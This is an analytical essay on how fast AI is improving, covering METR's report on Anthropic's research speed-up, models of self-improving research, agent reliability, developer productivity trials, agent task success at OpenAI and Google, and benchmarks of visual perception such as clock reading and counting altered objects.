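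Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. From a similar figure, METR's Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have made each researcher more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when an agent can write long programs with almost no effort. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

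METR's independence matters more than usual because the public has to rely on its judgement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. AP reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). So there is little sign that METR simply repeated what Anthropic wanted, but Anthropic still decided which evidence readers could see.

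In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". To test the 80% figure, that report would have to show how progress changed in teams that used AI to different degrees, or at least how fast the other inputs grew.

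### Other explanations for the speed-up

Rising spending is the most obvious alternative explanation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's progress comes from investment in compute that is growing even faster than its capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But companies also use compute to test ideas and run AI agents, which METR's statement doesn't cover.

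The two explanations also overlap. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on running agents and they do useful research, both AI and spending caused the result. A forecast depends on whether Anthropic can keep increasing that spending, and on how much the same money would have achieved with the weaker models of 2024. The public report doesn't give enough information to answer either question.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might also have contributed. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, grants that these may have started the speed-up but argues that they can't explain why it has lasted. That is a good argument against a single event, such as one breakthrough, but a weaker one against an input that keeps growing, such as compute for experiments.

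Alternatively, Anthropic may have been catching up, which would fit METR's caution about unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already found, then slow down once it reaches their level.

The timing doesn't fit this very well, because Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving quickly when its public ones were already at or near the top of the rankings. The earlier rate also doesn't look especially slow. In a pseudonymous post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15. Epoch AI's figure for the whole industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's may not use quite the same scale.

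The same post fits the chart with a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If that is right, part of the 1.9 came from a single large model and won't recur every year. The chart has too few models to show how much of the change was a jump.

The index may also exaggerate the speed-up because it mostly measures verifiable tasks, which reinforcement learning improves most. In that case Anthropic's speed-up would be real, but it would cover a narrower range of work than "capabilities" suggests.

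### When a feedback loop speeds up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the study. Her argument has four steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate. She uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.
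2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement goes up with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of $2^2$ to $3^2$, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising.
4. After some months of this, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by about 10.

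Her result is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but both numbers are so uncertain that this is weak confirmation. The choice of exponent matters a great deal. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to rise about 6-fold with a square root (an exponent of 0.5), but 21-fold with an exponent of 0.3 and only 3.7-fold with 0.7.

Whether such a loop keeps speeding up depends on a race between more labour and harder ideas. A simple version of the standard economic model of research is

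$$g = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{b}}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency $A$, $R$ is the amount of research labour, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $b$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to $A$, because better algorithms let the same chips do more work. Then

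$$g = c\,A^{\lambda - b}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $b$, each improvement makes the next one come faster. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$, every doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by 19%. If $b$ is 0.75 instead, every doubling lowers it by 16%, so the loop gradually dies out even though AI does all the work.

Nobody outside the companies has good estimates of these exponents. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. AI also doesn't do all the research yet. Staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people. The work people still have to do limits the gain. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, a project would still take half as long as before.

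### How much a constraint would slow the trend

The growth rates of compute and algorithms give a rough idea of what would happen if one of them slowed. Growth of 4.5 times a year in compute and 3 times in algorithms multiplies to 13.5 times a year. In logarithms, compute contributes 1.50 and algorithms 1.10, so compute supplies about 58% of the total. If the time horizon's current doubling time of 3.6 months depends on that total, slower growth would change the dates for the 50% horizon like this:

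| Scenario | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| Compute grows only 2.3 times a year | 4.9 months | July 2027 | December 2028 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 6.2 months | September 2027 | August 2029 |
| Compute stops growing | 8.5 months | February 2028 | September 2030 |

These dates leave out AI's own contribution to research, which could make them earlier. They also treat compute and algorithms as independent, although a compute shortage would limit the experiments researchers can run and so slow algorithmic progress too. The last row is therefore probably too early. Even so, a shortage of chips or money would have to be severe to keep month-long software tasks out of reach for many years. Someone who expects those tasks to stay out of reach that long needs a further reason, such as a sharp rise in difficulty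 at that length or a long, enforced pause.

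## From test scores to real work

If the trend in time horizons continues, models will complete half of METR's month-long software tasks sometime in 2027. But METR, quoted by Witkin, lists several ways those tasks differ from a job. A program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks penalize a mistake or require the model to make a limited resource last. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

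### Reliability over many steps

A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a measure based on 50% success doesn't address reliability, and that models would still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at a threshold of 80% or 95%.

Jobs with many steps make the problem worse, just as long answers did in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. If all $n$ steps must succeed, each independently with probability $p$, the whole job succeeds with probability $p^n$:

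| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

This calculation no longer holds if the model can notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose it notices a failed step with probability $d$ and then tries that step once more. The chance of getting through the step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

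With $p = 0.95$ and $d = 0.9$, $p'$ is about 0.993, and all 20 steps succeed 86% of the time instead of 36%. Programming suits this kind of repair because code that fails to run produces an error message. A plausible but wrong figure in a market report produces none, so $d$ is much lower. Some steps, such as emailing a customer, also can't be redone.

Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, so that its chance of finishing is found by multiplying its chances of getting through each minute. METR's data show that this rule fits real models badly. Given Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and success on 3% of 24-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve gives 27 minutes and 28%, so Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than the rule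 predicts and more reliable on long ones.

Error correction may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Opus 4.5, like GPT-5, always succeeds at some tasks of a given length and always fails at others. If so, an employer could get reliable work from a model with a mediocre average score by finding out which tasks it always does correctly.

### Radiologists after 2016

The past ten years in radiology show what happens when image classifiers move from tests to real work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

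In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network on a collection of about 112,000 chest X-rays. They compared it with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 test images, using a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The network did better, scoring 0.435 against the radiologists' average of 0.387.

But a network like this could do much worse at another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained one on X-rays from two American institutions. It rated a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from those institutions, but 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. The network had also learned features that revealed almost perfectly where an X-ray came from. It could use this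 to help predict pneumonia, because about 34% of the X-rays from one institution showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other.

Later systems passed a far more demanding test. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, but the final results, published in January 2026, also showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without).

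Even so, radiologists are still in demand. Mousa (2025), writing in *Works in Progress*, reports that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was 48% higher than in 2015. She also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software did all the interpreting instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases ($1/0.64$). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of cases grew to less than 1.6 times its current level.

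Regulation and liability also slow the change. In 2026 a radiologist still signs most reports. A few products are allowed to work alone within narrow limits. ChestLink, for example, has had European approval since 2022 to report on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. For some kinds of image, software now does roughly what he predicted. But his advice about training was bad, because he treated one task as the whole job. A doctor who began a five-year American residency in 2016 would have finished in 2021, with many years of well-paid work ahead.

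### Trials with software developers

Researchers can test this more quickly in programming, because they can decide at random which tasks developers may use AI for. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

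METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with zero effect. The change between the trials is more informative. If we treat the first two rows as independent samples with 95% intervals, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But their independence is doubtful because the same ten people took part in both trials.

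METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement. The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those asked said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial shows no saving.

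Other problems make it less clear whether the estimated saving is too high or too low. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some also said that the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed. METR thinks its figures probably understate the saving.

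Surveys avoid the refusals but rely on people's own estimates, and developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the tools of early 2026, and their median estimates were that the tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the effect is this large.

### More code than finished software

A developer who finishes tasks faster doesn't necessarily release more software. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

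Work that AI speeds up less could explain most of this gap. If coding had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would raise releases by 30%. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. Users' limited time to try new programs may explain why downloads did not rise.

Faster coding can also create more work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with similar projects that did not. The projects using Cursor produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code also became more complex and stayed that way, which the researchers think helped slow the projects down. Stronger agents may write cleaner code or simplify old code, so applying this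 result to the tools of late 2026 would require new data.

Finished products that people use are therefore better evidence that AI has overcome a limit on producing useful software than counts of code are, though the products take longer to appear.

### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have the strongest models and know how to use them, so their own work should be a favourable setting for AI. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The agents still rarely did high-level planning.

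More than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to irtafax's Ukrainian report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

OpenAI's November report has more detail on what agents finish alone. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. Here they are together with further figures from iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

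| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and test environments | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

(The categories come from different breakdowns, so some overlap.)

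OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) also reports. In a hypothetical case, researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code for running and serving models. If monitoring went from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents had not improved. Researchers may also have started delegating harder tasks as the agents got better, which would hide real progress.

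Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data to argue that the popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long. For Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, he estimates about nine minutes. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data show directly because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible requests, or from faults in the agents' tools. He says this adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions.

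Forecasters often estimate the 80% horizon from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as Naam's figures. Naam acknowledges that METR expected some gap, because it times tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, the estimates would be about three and four times as long as Naam's figures. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow by that much in six or seven months.

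Part of the remaining gap may come from how people estimate the times. Even in its January 2026 task set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Using METR's direct measurement of 3.1 hours for an early Claude Mythos, rather than a figure inferred from the index, would reduce the gap with OpenAI from 33-fold to 12-fold. But that comparison favours the benchmark, because OpenAI's researchers had newer models in October.

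Naam's more serious claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict, so the gap is widening. The two success rates in OpenAI's report allow a rough check. We can place the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's kind of curve through both:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
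| October 2026 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because two points don't determine the curve at short lengths, and rounding alone could move either 80% figure by several minutes. Still, the calculation shows how METR's trend and Naam's complaint could both be right. The 50% horizon is more useful to someone who can discard failures, and the 80% horizon to someone who needs dependable work.

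According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify. People disagree about what this gap means. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites an earlier chart by Naam to argue against a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's results and other benchmarks. Hanania doesn't test Naam's figures, so his agreement adds no evidence. Naam wants Anthropic, which has published less detail, to release comparable data.

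OpenAI's researchers value the agents far more than one might expect from a 16-minute horizon. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. These are self-reports from people who build the product, so they may be exaggerated.

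Still, an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can save time. Suppose a task takes a person $w$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and giving it instructions and checking its work take $c$ hours. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, delegating takes $c + (1-p)w$ hours on average, which is less than $w$ whenever

$$c < p\,w$$

For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, delegating saves time if instructions and checking take less than about 83 minutes. If they take 30 minutes, the average time spent per task falls from 3 hours to 2.1. If they take two hours, it rises to 3.6. This assumes that the check catches every failure, which is doubtful for some research tasks, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.

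### Tasks that need judgement

Checking takes longest when no program can grade the work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering and still produce research that experts don't accept.

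METR added tasks of this kind to the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A result of zero is less conclusive when the number of attempts is small. If METR had scored 20 designs, for example, finding none useful would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. The staff were also judging whether the designs would be useful to METR, so they might have rejected a good evaluation that suited another purpose.

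Newer models show signs of improvement. METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff, since otherwise the two findings would conflict. A change of category also doesn't show how fast models are improving. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

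OpenAI's account of its own models also suggests that the limit is moving. According to Infobae, the pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

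These are recollections from a few employees, and it is hard to tell whose idea something was in a long conversation. A better test would be to have experts choose from research proposals by people and by models, without knowing which are which, and then to run the chosen projects. That would take months, while a program can mark a coding task in minutes, so claims that AI lacks research judgement will probably take longer to settle than claims about code.

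## Visual perception: one present limit judged step by step

Claims about simple vision are easier to settle than claims about research judgement, because a tester can draw pictures whose correct answers are certain. Critics often say that general-purpose models can't reliably see simple things in images that people see at once. A testable version is:

"On 31 December 2028, no general-purpose model on public sale will be able to correctly answer 95% of new picture questions in each of four categories: counting up to nine objects, reading ordinary clocks, judging how lines and shapes relate, and counting the parts of altered familiar objects, such as a dog with five legs. Each category has 250 questions, and adults get at least 95% of them right within 20 seconds. The model gets one attempt per question. It may use any prompt written in advance, its usual reasoning, and tools to crop and enlarge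 the picture, at a cost of at most $0.10 per question."

The claim allows enlargement because a person can also lean closer. It excludes programs built only to read clocks.

### How a picture reaches a language model

In a common design, software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares called patches. A picture 336 pixels wide and high, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch is a list $x_i$ of 588 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model turns each list into a vector:

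$$z_i = E x_i + p_i$$

$E$ is a table of trained parameters, and $p_i$ records the patch's position. A vision encoder, usually a transformer like the one in CLIP, then combines information across patches to produce a new vector $h_i$ for each. A projection layer converts $h_i$ into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. The language model takes these vectors as input together with the question.

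Detail can disappear at several points. If software shrinks a photograph from 2,016 to 336 pixels across, a three-pixel gap between two lines becomes half a pixel. The encoder may drop details that captions rarely mention, such as the exact distance between two circles. In many models, the encoder also processes the picture independently of the question, so it can't focus on the relevant part. The language model may also fail to use details it receives.

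### "Vision language models are blind"

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested four leading models on BlindTest, a set of seven simple tasks with lines, letters and shapes. (The table splits one task, counting overlapping shapes, into circles and pentagons.)

| Task | Guessing | Mean of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count where two lines cross | 33% | 57% | 75% |
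| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 91% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count paths on a simple subway map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

The four models averaged 58% overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100%. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these scores are out of date, but the follow-up experiments still help to explain the failures.

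When the researchers moved the circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's counting accuracy rose from 66% to 100%, so it had understood the question and could count that far. Image size made little difference for most models, which is evidence against shrinking of the images as the main cause. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output in two small open models. The classifiers could tell whether circles overlapped, or how often lines crossed, at least 99.47% of the time. In those models, the encoder had preserved the detail, but the language model failed to use it. This doesn't prove that the fault was easy to fix, because a classifier trained for one question can find information that is hard to use in any other way.

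Reasoning at length didn't help then. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73% without it, and its reasoning version scored 72%.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Models have since come close to the maximum score on harder-looking picture exams, including MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions, and CharXiv, which has scientific charts, according to *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026). High scores on such exams are weak evidence that models can see, because models can answer some questions from knowledge alone. *BabyVision* (2026) cites a finding that models could score 42.9% on an earlier MMMU without seeing the pictures.

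BabyVision tests visual skills that children have before they can talk, and *KidVis* (2026) tests skills they have by the age of six or seven. ClockBench covers analogue clocks. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* gives the human baseline, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a newer top score. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that students found easy and chatbots got wrong. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) asks about familiar things with an unusual number of parts.

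| Test | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidVis | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 95.3% (ages 6 to 7) |
| BabyVision, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| ClockBench, early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 50.1% | 90.7% |
| Blind-Spots-Bench, image questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | Not measured |
| CounterCount, altered pictures | Gemma 4 31B | 64.6% | 97.5% |

The blog Halfbuilt (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 leads ClockBench and that Anthropic's Claude scores only 8.9%. None of these results comes from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so they probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

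BabyVision scores have risen since January. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed the open model Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% in June. Its developer reported that score, and may have used different tools or prompts from the original test. In January, scores differed widely between tasks. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the best model counted stacks of blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, compared with 100% for people. Gemini 3 Pro traced lines through crossings with 83.3% accuracy, while most other models scored zero.

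Santelmo and colleagues found that no model scored above 60% at counting objects in pictures. They chose questions that models failed in October 2025 and then removed any that models solved easily, so the scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on ordinary pictures. Only about 43 of the 235 questions ask for a text answer about a picture, so Gemini's score has a standard error of about 7 points. Its lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 58.7%, could be chance.

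Which model and settings a tester uses can matter more than the task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether commercial models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed:

| Model | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

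Someone who tried only Gemini would have reported a clear limit, although GPT was already above 95%.

### Why clocks are hard

ClockBench scores have probably risen from 18.9% to 50.1% in about seven months, a large gain but a smaller one than the launch results suggest. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports a best score of 13.3% at the launch in September 2025, when people scored 89.1%. The test or its scoring has apparently changed since then. Claude Opus 4.1 had 5.6% at launch and has 8.3% on the current leaderboard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at launch, now has 18.9%.

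Longer reasoning often lowers scores on this test. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. Qwen3-VL fell from 39.4% to 14.4% in its thinking version. A tester who assumed that more reasoning always helps, and so tested only the reasoning versions, would have underestimated what these models can do.

*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (synthsentience, 2026), an informal study written with an AI model, separates three causes of failure. First, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly named the letter a pointer indicated in all 185 trials where the tip reached the letter, but in only about half of those where the pointer was shorter. Models also mixed up the two hands, though this error almost vanished when the hands had different colours and the prompt explained the colours. Finally, models tended to name the nearest numeral as the hour, so they read 7:45 as 8:45. A reminder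 of the rule for reading the hour corrected some of these answers but made both models read 1:15 as 12:15. This last error isn't visual, so better encoders alone wouldn't fix it.

Limited training data is another plausible cause. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, suspected that the data contained too few clocks showing different times. They tested whether extra training on clocks taught GPT-4.1 to read them or only to recognise patterns, and found that it generalised poorly to different clocks. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro came within five minutes of the right time on 41.0% of clean clock pictures, but on only 25.4% when the viewpoint and lighting changed.

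By November 2026, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) had used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialised clock reader, to check whether generated clocks were readable. This suggests some trust in newer models but doesn't measure their accuracy.

### Answering from expectation

A model that reports four legs on every dog will usually be right without counting. To test whether models answer this way, researchers alter the picture so that the expected answer is wrong.

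In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on altered animals, logos, flags, game boards and other patterns. The models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones, where about 76% of their answers matched the normal version. When the researchers removed the background, accuracy rose to 38% and the share of answers matching the normal version fell to 35%, so the background was prompting many of the errors. People working against a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, which suggests that some pictures were hard for them too.

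CounterCount has simpler pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs, each with a normal picture and a version with parts added or removed. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

Poor counting alone does not explain which wrong answers the models chose. Each question had four options, so random miscounting would put about a third of the errors on the normal count, but 77% were there. The models gave the normal count for 39.1% of altered pictures and the other two wrong counts for 11.4% together, or 5.7% each on average. If miscounts fell equally on all three wrong options, they would account for about 6 of the 39 points. The other 33, or two-thirds of all errors, would come from models giving the count they expected. That share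 would be somewhat lower if models often miscount by one, because the normal count is often only one away from the correct one.

Models missed removals far more often than additions. They gave the normal count for about 65% of pictures with a part removed, but for 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

The human score of 97.5% is for the majority answer of 25 people, so individuals may do worse. If each person were right only 75% of the time, independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. This is why the claim at the start of this section requires individual scores.

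Alzahrani and colleagues also switched reasoning off by default, which could have made the models seem less capable than they are. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that counts might be unrealistic raised it by 4.3 points. But the researchers didn't report reasoning results for the two commercial models, and the models couldn't enlarge the pictures in either experiment. In Vo and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini became more accurate the longer it worked with image tools, although it used them on only 30% of questions. Nobody has yet shown how the best models of late 2026 perform with full reasoning and image tools.

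Worked examples might also help. Vo and colleagues found that they didn't, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues that they can. The paper also shows why people need to check such tests. Only 110 of its 302 candidate pictures for counting were acceptable, partly because image generators also seem to default to the familiar version.

This matters little for captioning holiday photographs but more for inspection, where the job is to notice when a part is missing. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of original pictures but only 15.1% of altered ones, and nearly all its errors gave the count one would normally expect. It was right on 85.1% of altered industrial pictures and 31.5% of altered medical ones, though it was right on only 60.8% of the medical originals.

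### Pictures altered to mislead

Adversarial robustness is resistance to small changes that someone makes to an image in order to mislead a model. People often can't see the changes. On a standard test with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and may change by at most 8. A classifier $f$ is robust on a picture $x$ with label $y$ if

$$f(x + \delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_j |\delta_j| \le 8$$

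Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly under every allowed change. Testers can't try every change, so they use a standard set of attacks, and so the measured score is an upper limit on the true one.

Ordinary classifiers get about 99% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, but almost none of the pictures altered to fool them. The best score on such altered pictures was 66.6% in June 2022, below what Hypermind's forecasters had expected. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) raised it to about 74%, and *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) raised it to 75.3%. Later work may have added a few points.

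In log-odds, the record rose by about 0.17 a year between mid-2022 and the end of 2024. The best ClockBench score rose at a rate of about 2.5 a year, about 15 times as fast.

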